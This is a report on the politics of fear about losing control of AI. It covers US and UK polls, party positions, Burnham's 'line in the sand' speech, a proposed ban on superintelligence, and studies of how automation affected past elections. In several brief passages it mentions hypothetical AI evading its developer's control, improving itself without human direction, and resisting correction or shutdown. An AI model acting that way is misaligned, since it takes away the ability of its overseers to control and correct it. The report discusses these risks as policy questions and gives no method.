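The figures don't show which candidates talked about losing control. California Governor Newsom has the clearest record on the issue. In 2024, he vetoed Wiener's AI safety bill, and a year later he signed a narrower one that requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. The law's definition of those risks includes an AI model "evading the control" of its developer or user. But a candidate who signed such a law could still spend an entire primary campaigning on other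 issues, such as electricity bills.

Shapiro, another possible candidate, has recently focused on data centers. Mills and Curi also mention proposals for "kill switches", which would let people shut down an AI system, but don't connect them with any particular 2028 candidate. These proposals respond to the fear of losing control and are easy to explain in a debate.

Among Republicans, Vance has sided with Trump on AI, while DeSantis, who ran for president in 2024, has disagreed with him about state regulation. If both ran in 2028, Republican primary voters could choose between candidates with different positions on AI.

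### Which party voters trust on AI

In March 2026, neither party had an advantage with voters on AI. NBC News interviewed 1,000 registered voters between February 27 and March 3, and 57 percent thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, while 34 percent thought the opposite. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 20 percent thought Republicans were better on AI and 19 percent thought Democrats were. Another 33 percent said neither party was good on the issue, and 24 percent saw little difference between them.

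The Republican lead of one point means nothing. For two answers to the same question in one poll, the gap that chance alone could plausibly produce is about

1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n is the number of people surveyed. Here it comes to 3.9 points. The more interesting result is that 57 percent of voters gave neither party an advantage, so in March neither party owned the issue in Petrocik's sense.

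Likely voters trusted Democrats more than Republicans to respond to AI in a YouGov poll that Mills and Curi cite, conducted from September 18 to 21. This was just after Trump's first posts about the hoax. The posts may have helped the Democrats, but nobody can tell without a YouGov result from shortly before them. Rishi Bharwani of Reset Tech said that AI had started as a "jump ball" between the parties and that Democrats were now "taking a meaningful advantage".

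The largest Democratic lead is 21 points on data centers, in the post-election survey of battleground districts. Hart Research conducted the survey for Climate Power, an advocacy group that wants data centers to run on clean energy. NJTODAY.NEWS reports that voters in the survey also said, by 56 to 20 percent, that Trump and Republicans put data centers ahead of the American people.

Climate Power wants Democrats in Congress to adopt its energy policies, so it benefits from a poll showing that the issue helped them. Voters also favored Democrats on most subjects. But the 21-point lead was more than twice the party's lead in the national House vote in late October, so that general preference may not explain all of it. Advertising probably helped. Democrats spent $234 million on ads that mentioned AI data centers and Republicans spent $71 million, according to AdImpact figures in Climate Power's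 memo, which cover a longer period than the fall campaign.

Voters may therefore be starting to see data centers, and perhaps AI in general, as an issue that Democrats handle better. Nobody seems to have asked voters which party they trust more to keep AI under human control. People who trust Democrats to lower their electricity bills might not trust them to stop a rogue AI agent, and might trust Republicans more if they see it as a national security problem.

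### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

An issue becomes partisan when party leaders take clearly different positions and voters learn which position belongs to which party. Many voters then adopt their own party's view, as Gabriel Lenz found on other issues. Politicians who disagree with their party face pressure to change their minds or keep quiet, which makes the difference between the parties clearer. Climate change went through this process in the United States, and Trump invited Republicans to think about AI in the same way when he compared the two.

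If that has begun, Democrats and Republicans should be moving apart in the polls.

| Date | What people said | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Government should regulate AI more | 72% | 52% | 20 |
| March–April 2026 | Concerned about AI ending the human race | 52% | 48% | 4 |
| Around the end of May 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| September 2026 | Against building data centers for AI | 75% | 47% | 28 |
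| September 2026 | Risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |

The first row, from the poll that Miller and Iyer describe, shows that Democrats and Republicans were already 20 points apart in 2024 when asked about regulation, so the gap may not have grown as sharply after the spring as it first appears. Republicans tend to be warier of regulation in general, so the 2024 gap may reflect their view of government more than their view of AI. Majorities in both parties wanted more rules, even though Republicans had just promised in their platform to repeal some.

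The two questions about speed offer the best comparison. The gap on them grew from 5 points in May to about 25 in October. YouGov asked the first and the Associated Press and NORC asked the second, so some of the change may come from the pollsters' methods, though probably not all of it. Much of the apparent change is among Republicans, as one would expect if they were following Trump.

However, on YouGov's question about the end of the human race, liberals rather than conservatives accounted for almost all of the change since 2023. Trump's posts alone can't explain the gap on data centers either. The *Times* published its poll on September 15, a day after the first posts, so it must have done most or all of the interviews before them.

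Politicians haven't divided neatly along party lines. Garrity, a Republican, wanted a moratorium on data centers when a Democratic governor didn't, Texas Republicans warned about a risk to humanity, and Hawley and a Democrat wrote a bill on loss of control. On *Newsweek*'s scorecard, the parties' averages were far apart on data centers but close on safety. So AI is becoming a partisan issue, but faster on data centers and the pace of development than on whether people could lose control.

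If the parties divided over the risk of losing control of AI, voters who fear it might find it easier to act on their fear, because they could tell the candidates apart. But fewer of them might have a reason to change their vote. Suppose 100 people have this fear, 80 of them Democrats and 20 Republicans, and all of them know the Democrats take the danger more seriously. The 80 were going to vote Democratic anyway, so only the 20 have a reason to switch, and their own party's leader keeps telling them the danger is a hoax.

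## Has the fear entered party politics outside the United States?

In Britain, the fear of losing control of AI has reached the prime minister and dozens of members of Parliament, but the parties hardly compete over it. Around recent elections in Japan, Germany, Canada and Australia, politicians talked about AI mainly as a way to grow the economy or improve government. Public opinion doesn't explain this difference well, because people in very different countries want governments to put safety ahead of innovation.

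### Burnham's line in the sand

On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament, that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warned of a tipping point after which AI could make itself more capable without human direction, in ways people might not understand or be able to control. His warning describes something close to loss of control in the strict sense, much closer than most of what American candidates discussed in the midterms.

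Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree to a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

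Only the ability to step in is specifically about loss of control. Openness and outside checks could help with almost any danger, and keeping AI from bad actors is about misuse.

Burnham relied heavily on a letter from the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. He read parts of it aloud in the session transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The Institute believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though it was "highly uncertain". It was also unsure whether AI could ever build better AI without humans. In his own statement that day, Burnham sounded much more certain, saying that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point".

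Burnham also had to deal with a more familiar danger, cyberattacks. Attackers had recently hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and he said the speed and nature of the attack suggested they had used AI tools. He told the committee that organizations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Two days later, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account in case of such attacks, according to Barker (2026) in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*.

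If people directed those attacks, the attacks were misuse of AI rather than loss of control. But an attack on the benefits system is easier to picture than AI that improves itself. If British polls show more fear of AI in early 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the attacks or the prospect of self-improving AI caused it.

In the summer, few people would have predicted Burnham's speech. After Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister in June, Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) suggested that Burnham, the likely successor, might be less vocal about technology. Starmer had also wanted guardrails on AI, but the dangers he described of removing them, in the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister’s speech at London Tech Week 2026* (2026), were that some communities would fall behind, wealth and power might end up in fewer hands, and children might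 be less safe online.

In September, Burnham told the United Nations that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for the most advanced AI. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that President Trump had told the same meeting a few hours earlier he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence".

The British government was interested in keeping AI under control before this. In January it was backing a project to distribute up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI controllable, according to *AI Systems* (2026), Parallel Parliament's record of a House of Lords debate. Burnham also credited Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, with founding the AI Security Institute when he was prime minister.

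So far, Burnham has offered principles, money for testing and a new Cabinet committee, but no binding rules for the companies that build advanced AI. In October, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as struggling to agree on how far such rules should go and which risks they should address. That month, Narayan complained of too much "doomerism" about AI among politicians, according to Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). The G20 summit in Manchester isn't until November 2027, and Barker thinks Burnham's timeline could shift dramatically before then.

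### British parties since 2024

Britain last held a general election in July 2024. *How might AI be regulated following the UK general election?* (2024), a guide by the law firm CMS to five parties' manifestos, lists many promises about AI but none about losing control of it.

| Party | 2024 manifesto | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Binding rules for companies building the most powerful AI; fewer planning barriers to data centers | Seeks a global agreement on human control; opposes a British ban on superintelligence |
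| Conservatives | More computing power; AI in health care; research on safe use | Warn that too much regulation would drive AI companies away |
| Liberal Democrats | A clear framework for regulating AI; common international standards | Support for British technology, skills and digital sovereignty |
| Greens | Precautionary regulation; protection for workers and creators | A pause on new data centers; a crackdown on AI |
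| Reform UK | No mention of AI | – |

Labour came closest to raising the fear of losing control of AI in 2024. Computer Weekly quotes its promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". A party mainly worried about bias or jobs would have had less reason to single out those companies. But the same sentence also promised a ban on sexually explicit deepfakes, and a voter could easily have read both promises as ordinary consumer protection.

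Once in office, Labour talked more about what AI could do for the country. *A Critical Appraisal of Labour's AI Agenda* (Critch and Luke, 2025) describes a government that presented AI as a tool for economic growth, a more efficient state and better public services. Burnham's speech added a warning to that agenda but didn't replace it. He told the committee that he wanted the most benefit from AI and didn't want "to create a sense that all is doom".

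The Greens have moved the furthest. When the party adopted an AI policy in 2023, Jack Lenox, the councillor who helped write it, talked about jobs and artists' ownership of their work, according to North Lancs Green Party's *Councillor Jack Lenox's AI motion passes at Green Party Conference* (2023). In August 2026, the party's leader, Zack Polanski, called for a pause on building data centers because of drought and energy use. Sky News' *Greens propose AI crackdown in new policy push after 'existential' warnings* (2026) reports that by September the party was proposing much stricter rules for AI. The proposal followed warnings about human survival, but the party already had other concerns about AI.

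The other opposition parties have mostly kept their focus on growth and national independence. Koopman (2026) reports in *Kemi Badenoch* that the Conservative leader said AI companies "won't come here" if Britain regulated too much. *A Liberal Vision for AI*, by Collins and Clement-Jones, presents the Liberal Democrat spokespeople's plan to support British technology as part of a "digital sovereign strategy". Sovereignty is about which country or company controls AI, which is a different concern from the fear that nobody might control it.

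In 2024, *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for*, an article by political scientists in The Loop, recommended the Conservatives to British voters who wanted freer innovation, and Labour or the Liberal Democrats to those who wanted innovation with guardrails. The parties offered a real choice on regulation, but the article wouldn't have helped a voter who wanted to know which party would stop the development of a system that nobody could switch off.

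### The campaign to ban superintelligence

In Britain, the most direct response to the fear comes from individual politicians in several parties. On September 8, 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced a bill to ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. Three days later, more than 70 members of the Commons and Lords asked Burnham to support it and to seek an international agreement. They included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians, and 15 were former ministers (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government said the bill was not the right approach.

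Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a member outside the government make a short speech in favor of a proposed bill. These bills rarely become law, and members often use them to draw attention to a subject.

In December 2025, the LabourList article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposed making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal and having the AI Security Institute enforce the ban. More than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties supported a related statement. Des Browne, a former Labour defense secretary, argued that every government should be able to accept a ban, because no state has an interest in "a technology that no one can control" (Browne, 2026).

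Supporters have also tried to make the subject sound like ordinary politics. One told colleagues "we need to take back control" and said that Britain could not be truly sovereign if it allowed superintelligence, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. British voters of every party would recognize "take back control" as a slogan from the 2016 campaign to leave the European Union.

This support is limited evidence of pressure from voters. Seventy signatories are only about one in twenty members of the two houses. Members of the House of Lords never face an election, so they can warn about superintelligence without risking votes, and their warnings don't show that they expect to win any.

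The campaign has supporters in almost every major party, which makes it harder for people who fear losing control of AI to choose a party on that issue. The bill's sponsor belongs to Labour, but the Labour-led government opposes the bill. Voters in the Manhattan primary had the same difficulty choosing, because both leading candidates had supported the same AI safety law.

### What British voters want

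Britons readily support strict rules on AI when pollsters propose them. YouGov polled British adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, the group that later published the letter to Burnham. *TIME* reported that 60 percent supported outlawing AI smarter than humans, and 87 percent wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. These results have the same weakness as the American polls on regulation, because people could agree without giving anything up.

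In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues that support for regulation is now so broad that a new law could attract voters from both Reform UK and the Greens. Those parties disagree on most subjects, so an issue that appealed to both groups of voters would be valuable to Labour. But one would also expect broad agreement on an issue that decides few people's votes.

Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* tries to link opinions of AI to changes in party support. People who had left Labour saw more risks in AI than those who had stayed, felt less protected, and were more likely to say AI was moving too fast. Former Labour supporters who no longer trusted the state to act tended to go to Reform UK, while those who still did tended to go to the Greens.

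This pattern doesn't show that AI drove anyone away from Labour. People who are unhappy with a government often think it is failing to protect them from many things. Reform UK didn't mention AI in its 2024 manifesto, so its new supporters probably had other reasons to choose it. The worries that Diffusion reports were also mostly about everyday life. Seventy-four percent of people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 59 percent were concerned about its effect on mental well-being.

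### Team Mirai and other countries' elections

Japan's Team Mirai ("Team Future"), a party known for its focus on technology, wants the country to use more AI. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer and science fiction writer, founded it in May 2025. The party wants to use software, including AI, to gather the public's ideas, make government more efficient and show where political money goes. In the upper house election that July, it won about 2.6 percent of the party-list vote and one seat, which went to Anno. In February 2026, it won 11 of the 465 seats in the lower house.

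Team Mirai stood out in the 2026 campaign because it opposed a cut in the consumption tax, which most other parties wanted or were considering, and promised lower social insurance contributions instead. Some of its voters may have chosen it for that policy, or because it was new, rather than for its enthusiasm about AI. Its success still shows that a party can present itself as enthusiastic about AI without losing every voter who worries about the technology.

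In Germany, the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats formed a government after the February 2025 election. Their coalition agreement treated AI largely as an industrial project, with a program for 100,000 AI processors and a promise to apply the European Union's AI rules without much bureaucracy. These commitments were about growth and Germany's dependence on foreign technology, not about AI escaping control.

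Canada's Liberals, who won the election of April 2025, promised a tax credit for smaller companies that adopted AI and a criminal ban on distributing sexual deepfakes without consent. Neither measure concerns loss of control. The country's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, said soon afterward that Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation. Two of the scientists best known for those warnings, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, live in Canada, but their presence was evidently not enough to put the fear at the center of the government's program.

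The fear came closer to entering party politics in Australia, though through a government consultation rather than a campaign. In September 2024, the Labor government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, one of which would have required organizations to ensure people could intervene in a system. The proposal was as much about human oversight in uses such as hiring and health care as about powerful systems resisting correction. Labor won the May 2025 election, and that December it published a national AI plan that relied mainly on existing laws instead.

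The parties that won power in the four countries put other issues ahead of loss of control. These examples don't rule out that some party campaigned on it, since party programs can run to more than a hundred pages and a small party may well have included a line about it.

### What people in seven countries want

Politicians' emphasis on growth doesn't seem to come from voters. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025, with at least 2,000 people in each country. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose one proposal from each pair.

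Proposals to protect people from AI harms did 12 points better than proposals to promote innovation. That was about four times the effect of who would write the rules, or of whether they would be national or international. The 12 points actually understate how often people preferred safety. In about 43 percent of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't decide which one people chose. If safety proposals won 56 percent of the time overall, their success rate p against innovation proposals comes from

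0.56 = 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × p,

which gives about 0.61. People therefore chose safety about three times in five when they had to choose between the two. That is a clear majority, but much smaller than the 87 percent of Britons who wanted proof of safety when nobody asked them to give up anything for it.

The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and weaker still in India. In China it was too small to rule out chance. Respondents in Britain, Germany, Brazil, India and South Africa preferred international rules, which is encouraging for Burnham's compact. Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules, which is less encouraging because most of the leading AI companies are in those two countries.

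Before making their choices, people rated AI from 1 (always an opportunity for human society) to 7 (always a risk). Those who saw more risk generally supported regulation more and more strongly preferred safety over innovation. People who thought AI's consequences were unpredictable also leaned more toward safety. But Lundgren and Tallberg couldn't randomly assign people a level of worry, so these results don't show that worry caused the support. The rating also covered risks of every kind, not just runaway AI.

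Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology made no significant difference to support for AI regulation. This appears to conflict with research cited by NatCen, the organization behind the British Social Attitudes survey, in which ideology mattered more than self-interest. The two studies may have measured different things. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with three questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, which could miss people who take their view of AI from a party or leader they like.

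The study also found that well-educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs still preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than everyone else did. Politicians and their advisers mostly come from this group, which may help explain why governments talk so much about growth.

### Why some countries' politicians raise the issue

Public preferences alone can't explain the differences between countries. Britons, Germans and Americans had the strongest preference for safety in the experiment, yet Burnham warns about losing control, Trump calls the fear a hoax, and the German government has focused on building up an industry. Several other explanations are possible, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

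Proportional voting helps small parties enter parliament. Team Mirai won a seat in Japan with 2.6 percent of the vote in 2025, while Reform UK won about 14 percent in Britain in 2024 and got only five of 650 seats. But Team Mirai supports AI, and fear of losing control of AI is more prominent in Britain, where small parties have a harder time winning seats. Proportional voting could matter more if voters begin to choose parties based on this issue, as some did when green parties opposed nuclear power.

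A local AI industry may make politicians more likely to take up the fear of losing control of AI. There is some evidence for this in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. Burnham spoke to the heads of DeepMind and Anthropic two days before his speech, and said that people in the AI companies had told the government that intervention was needed. But an industry also gives politicians a reason not to restrict it. Badenoch wants to attract AI companies, and Trump doesn't want American ones to fall behind China's.

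Data centers have become an issue in Britain too. *Zack Polanski Calls for Temporary Ban on 'Energy Guzzling' Data Centres* (Sheera, 2026) reports that the country has more than 500 and that companies are expected to add at least 183. The Scottish government is considering a moratorium. In August, Labour and Green members of Parliament proposed a national moratorium in a motion that had 20 signatures, citing energy, water, the climate, local infrastructure and costs (UK Parliament, 2026). As in the United States, this is evidence that people are angry about data centers, but not that data centers make them fear losing control of AI.

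The explanation with the best evidence is that **leaders raise the fear**, although that evidence comes from one country. Britain's voting rules and AI industry barely changed between Starmer's speech in June and Burnham's in November, but Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister and the government's message changed. Burnham was also responding to cyberattacks, the AI Security Institute and the AI companies, so another prime minister might have given a similar speech. No poll yet shows whether he changed British voters' views.

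Organized campaigning may matter as much as any of these. ControlAI published the letter supporting Sobel's bill, and Pinsent Masons reports that the group is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. If such bills appear in countries with different voting rules and few AI companies, campaigning will look like a better explanation than voting rules or the presence of AI companies.

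## Have earlier fears of machines replacing workers changed elections?

Machines that replaced workers have probably changed election results, but mostly because people lost jobs and pay, not because they feared the future. Many of the voters who reacted didn't blame machines. The main exception is an English election in 1831, when voters did act on fear of the future, but they feared a revolution rather than machines.

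### Threshing machines and the election of 1831

In August 1830, farm laborers in Kent began to riot. Over the following months, laborers across England burned haystacks, demanded money from farmers and smashed threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Some sent threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing", so historians call these the Swing riots. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a rural laborer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine let one worker do the work of about five.

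In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned the machines, most of them for farms being sold or leased with one. They added machines listed in farming surveys and compared the locations with riot records for 9,674 parishes. People rioted in 26.1 percent of the parishes with machines and 13.6 percent of those without.

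Comparing parishes with and without threshing machines isn't enough to show that the machines caused unrest, because farmers may have bought them mainly in places that were already tense, or avoided buying them there. Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by their soil. Wheat was the only crop worth threshing with the early machines, and English farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines and fewer Swing riots, though they had been no calmer than other parishes before 1830.

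This is good evidence that the machines caused some of the unrest, but not of how much they caused. In the simple comparison, each extra machine was associated with about 0.35 more riots. In the comparison based on soil, the figure was about 6.5, which is hard to believe when the average parish had 0.3 riots. Caprettini and Voth think the lower figure is too low because newspaper advertisements mentioned few of the machines. Rioters attacked machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes had appeared in the advertisements.

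The laborers also had other reasons to riot, including a bad harvest and the loss of common land where they had kept animals. The effect of machines was about three times as strong in parishes far from factory towns, where laborers who lost their winter work had few other jobs to go to.

The rioters couldn't vote. At most 3 percent of the English population could, and many voters were the landowners and tenant farmers the laborers were threatening. In March 1831, a bill to reform Parliament passed the House of Commons by 302 votes to 301. The prime minister, Earl Grey, asked for a new election, which became in effect a referendum on reform. Grey's Whigs supported reform and nearly all the Tories opposed it.

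In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) counted the riots within 10 kilometers of each of the 244 English constituencies. They compared constituencies with similar populations, economies, voting rules and records of electing Whigs. Each additional riot nearby raised the Whigs' share of a constituency's seats by 0.47 percentage points.

Across England, the average Whig share rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of this 13.7-point increase to the riots, but the 5.2 points they report is only about 38 percent of it. Their other methods produced effects two to five times as large.

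Two checks make the result more convincing. The riots didn't predict how constituencies had voted in 1830, before most of the riots, so rioters hadn't chosen places that already leaned toward the Whigs. And riots 50 to 75 kilometers away had no clear effect.

Aidt and Franck conclude that voters who had seen the violence up close supported a limited reform to head off a revolution. Fear about the future therefore changed votes, but mainly among people who had seen the danger near their homes. Few voters in 2026 had similar firsthand experience on which to base a fear of losing control of AI.

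The riots did not influence everyone in politics. *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize* (Aidt and Franck, 2019), a later study of how members of Parliament voted that March, found that violent unrest in cities had some influence on them but rural unrest did not. Peaceful campaigning also played an important part.

Parliament passed the Reform Act in June 1832. It roughly doubled the electorate, but the farm laborers still couldn't vote. Some of the voters who had helped to pass it probably owned threshing machines and had no reason to want fewer of the machines.

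### The American automation debate of the early 1960s

While running for president in 1960, John F. Kennedy told union members in Michigan that automation could bring prosperity but also unemployment and deeper poverty. That year he also won an important primary in West Virginia, where coal companies had cut more than half of their mining jobs during the 1950s, partly because machines had replaced miners.

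Kennedy beat Richard Nixon by about 0.2 points in the popular vote in 1960, so almost any issue could have decided the election. But unemployment had risen above 6 percent by election day, which gave people a reason to vote against the party in the White House whether or not they worried about machines. No study seems to separate the effect of unemployment from the effect of that worry.

President Kennedy said the major domestic challenge of the decade was keeping everyone employed while automation replaced workers. In 1962 he signed a law that paid for retraining.

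In March 1964, a group of academics, writers and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Lyndon Johnson a more radical proposal, a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The three revolutions were in weapons, civil rights and "cybernation", the group's word for combining computers with machines that regulate themselves. The group expected cybernation to produce almost unlimited goods with very few workers. People could then no longer depend on jobs for a living, so the group wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income.

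That August, Congress created a commission on automation, and Johnson appointed union leaders, executives and academics to it. The commission let politicians respond to the worry without taking a side. Johnson won a landslide in November after a campaign dominated by other subjects. In RePass's study of that year, voters' top concerns were racial problems and civil rights.

The commission reported in early 1966 that machines eliminated particular jobs but not the need for work, and it blamed high unemployment mainly on slow economic growth. By then, a tax cut and spending on the Vietnam War had helped bring unemployment below 4 percent. The commission still recommended a minimum income and public jobs for people who couldn't find work, but the predicted mass unemployment hadn't happened, and public attention had shifted to Vietnam and other issues.

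In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) suggest a longer-term reason for the lack of resistance. Telephone operators and longshoremen lost their jobs to machines, but most American workers could move into better-paid work, and the middle class's share of national income rose until the 1970s.

The fear of automation could fade because the government published unemployment figures every month, and people could see that the predicted job losses hadn't happened. No comparable figure exists for the risk of losing control of AI. A year without incidents might reassure people, but it wouldn't show that the danger had passed.

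### Robots and the 2016 presidential election

Industrial robots offer much better data than the 1960s debate. Frey and colleagues asked whether they had helped Donald Trump win in 2016, and worked out the answer in five steps:

1. They calculated how much the number of robots per thousand workers had changed in each of 19 American industries between 2011 and 2015.
2. They looked up how many people worked in each industry in each of 722 local labor markets.
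3. They combined the two to estimate how exposed each area was to new robots.
4. They compared this exposure with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote from 2012 to 2016 in 3,108 counties.
5. They adjusted for other differences between the counties, such as education, race, unemployment and competition from China.

The third step uses the formula

exposure of an area = Σ (industry's share of local jobs × change in robots per thousand workers in that industry).

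An area with many car factories therefore gets a high score, and an area with many hotels gets a low one, even if nobody has counted the robots in either.

Exposure might also coincide with some other local problem that helped Trump. To reduce this risk, Frey and colleagues repeated the analysis using each area's mix of industries in 1980. In another version, they also replaced the American robot figures with European ones. The table shows how much the results vary. Its last column compares a county at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th.

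| Method | Republican gain per unit of exposure | Difference between the two counties |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustments | 2.0 points | 1.3 points |
| Adjusted for local conditions, offshoring and trade | 1.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Also comparing only counties in the same state | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Also using the 1980 mix of industries | 1.3 points | 0.9 points |
| Also using European robot figures | 6.8 points | 4.5 points |

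The estimate in the last row is too imprecise to be useful, because the European figures hardly predict exposure after all the adjustments. Frey and colleagues prefer the estimate of 1.3. This implies that robots added about 1.1 points to the Republican vote share in the average county, out of an average gain of 5.9 points.

They then calculated what would have happened if exposure to robots had risen less. A negative margin means Hillary Clinton would have won the state.

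| | Actual result | 10% less exposure | 75% less | 95% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's margin in Michigan | 0.22% | −0.20% | −2.92% | −3.75% |
| Trump's margin in Wisconsin | 0.76% | 0.66% | −0.05% | −0.26% |
| Trump's margin in Pennsylvania | 0.72% | 0.64% | 0.15% | −0.01% |
| Trump's electoral votes (270 needed) | 306 | 290 | 280 | 260 |

By the study's estimates, Clinton would have become president if there had been almost no new robots, but only by winning Pennsylvania by 0.01 percent, or a few hundred votes. If the true effect were 0.5 points per unit instead of 1.3, only Michigan would have gone to Clinton instead, and Trump would still have won with 290 electoral votes. The study is better evidence that robots helped Trump than that they decided the election.

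The biggest difficulty is separating the effect of robots on votes from the effect of trade. Car plants use many robots, and Trump also told car workers that trade deals had sent their jobs to Mexico. Frey and colleagues adjusted for Chinese imports and for jobs that companies could easily move abroad, which barely changed the result. But those adjustments may not capture the full appeal of Trump's attacks on trade in towns that make cars. Using the industries of 1980 doesn't solve the problem, since many of the same towns made cars then.

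The study also compares places rather than individual voters, so the people who moved toward Trump in a town with many robots may not have been the ones who lost work.

### Robots and the radical right in Western Europe

*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studied individual voters in 13 European countries between 1999 and 2015. The researchers couldn't judge each voter's vulnerability to robots from their current job alone, because a factory worker replaced by a robot might now have a job that robots hardly threatened, such as cleaning a restaurant, and would wrongly appear safe.

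They explained their solution in an earlier working paper, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were the Robots*. First, they used surveys from the early 1990s to estimate which jobs people of a given age, gender, education and region used to have. They then took voters from later surveys and predicted which jobs they would probably have had in that older economy. They gave each occupation a score for how easily machines could do it, and multiplied the result by how fast robots had spread in the voter's country:

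exposure = growth in robots × Σ (chance of having a job × how easily machines could do that job).

In an invented example, a man's background would have given him a 60 percent chance of factory work, with a score of 0.9, and a 40 percent chance of teaching, with a score of 0.1. His vulnerability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. If the number of robots in his country grew by 20 percent, his exposure is 0.58 × 0.2 = 0.116. The restaurant cleaner can still count as someone who lost out to robots because the calculation uses the jobs a person's background made likely, rather than the person's current job.

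Bocconi University, where the three researchers worked, reports that voters at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation were 3.5 percentage points more likely to support a radical-right party than those at the 25th. That is a large difference, because average support for such parties in the study was only about 5 percent. In the working paper, the researchers also used district election results from 14 countries. They found that left-wing parties gained nothing from automation, even though these parties offered more help to people who lost their jobs.

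The method also has a weakness. Within any one country and election, robot use had grown at the same rate for everyone, so people differed in exposure only because of their age, gender, education and region. Men with little education may vote for the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots. Anelli and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting for attitudes such as nativism and cultural traditionalism, and for exposure to globalization, and the effect remained. This makes other explanations less likely, but the adjustments can't remove every other difference between people with more and less exposure.

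In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, the researchers describe automation as one of many causes of that support. Stanig suspects that unhappy workers turned right partly because labor unions had declined.

Technology can also create satisfied voters. The working paper describes British research in which educated workers in industries that used a lot of computers became more likely to vote Conservative. People who benefit from AI might similarly vote for the party in power, which would partly offset the votes of those who lose their jobs.

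### Whom voters blame

Trump barely mentioned technology in 2016, according to Frey and colleagues. He promised to bring back mining and factory jobs and blamed their loss on trade and immigration. People who had lost work to robots could therefore vote for him without thinking about automation.

Some did know that machines were part of the problem. In a 2014 survey of Americans who were out of work, 35 percent said technology replacing jobs was a reason, and 32 percent said jobs going overseas. But knowing this doesn't seem to turn people against machines rather than foreigners. *Misattributed blame* (2021) uses a national survey from the 2016 election to show that workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and want less immigration. *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* finds, across 12 studies with more than 31,000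 people, that those who worry about automation tend to view immigrants more negatively.

Anelli and colleagues think voters find it hard to tell the effects of trade from those of technology. Radical-right parties offer protection from both, in general terms, and promise to "take back control" from forces beyond the nation's borders. British politicians who want to ban superintelligence have used almost the same words about a very different danger.

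The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments to test whether voters would change their views if they knew how much machines threaten their jobs, and later published the results as *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022). Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people kept their views against trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was the bigger threat to jobs. The Berkman Klein Center (2019) reports that the information also didn't increase support for policies to prepare workers for future changes in technology.

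Zhang's results don't contradict the studies of robots and voting, because losing a job can change someone's vote even if reading about lost jobs doesn't. The experiments tested the effect of a short piece of information, and years of campaigning by a party might have a larger effect.

A laid-off worker has less money whether or not they understand why, and can respond by voting against whoever is in office. People who fear losing control of AI have no such loss to react to yet, so the robot studies are weak evidence about how a warning can affect votes.

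### Jobs exposed to AI

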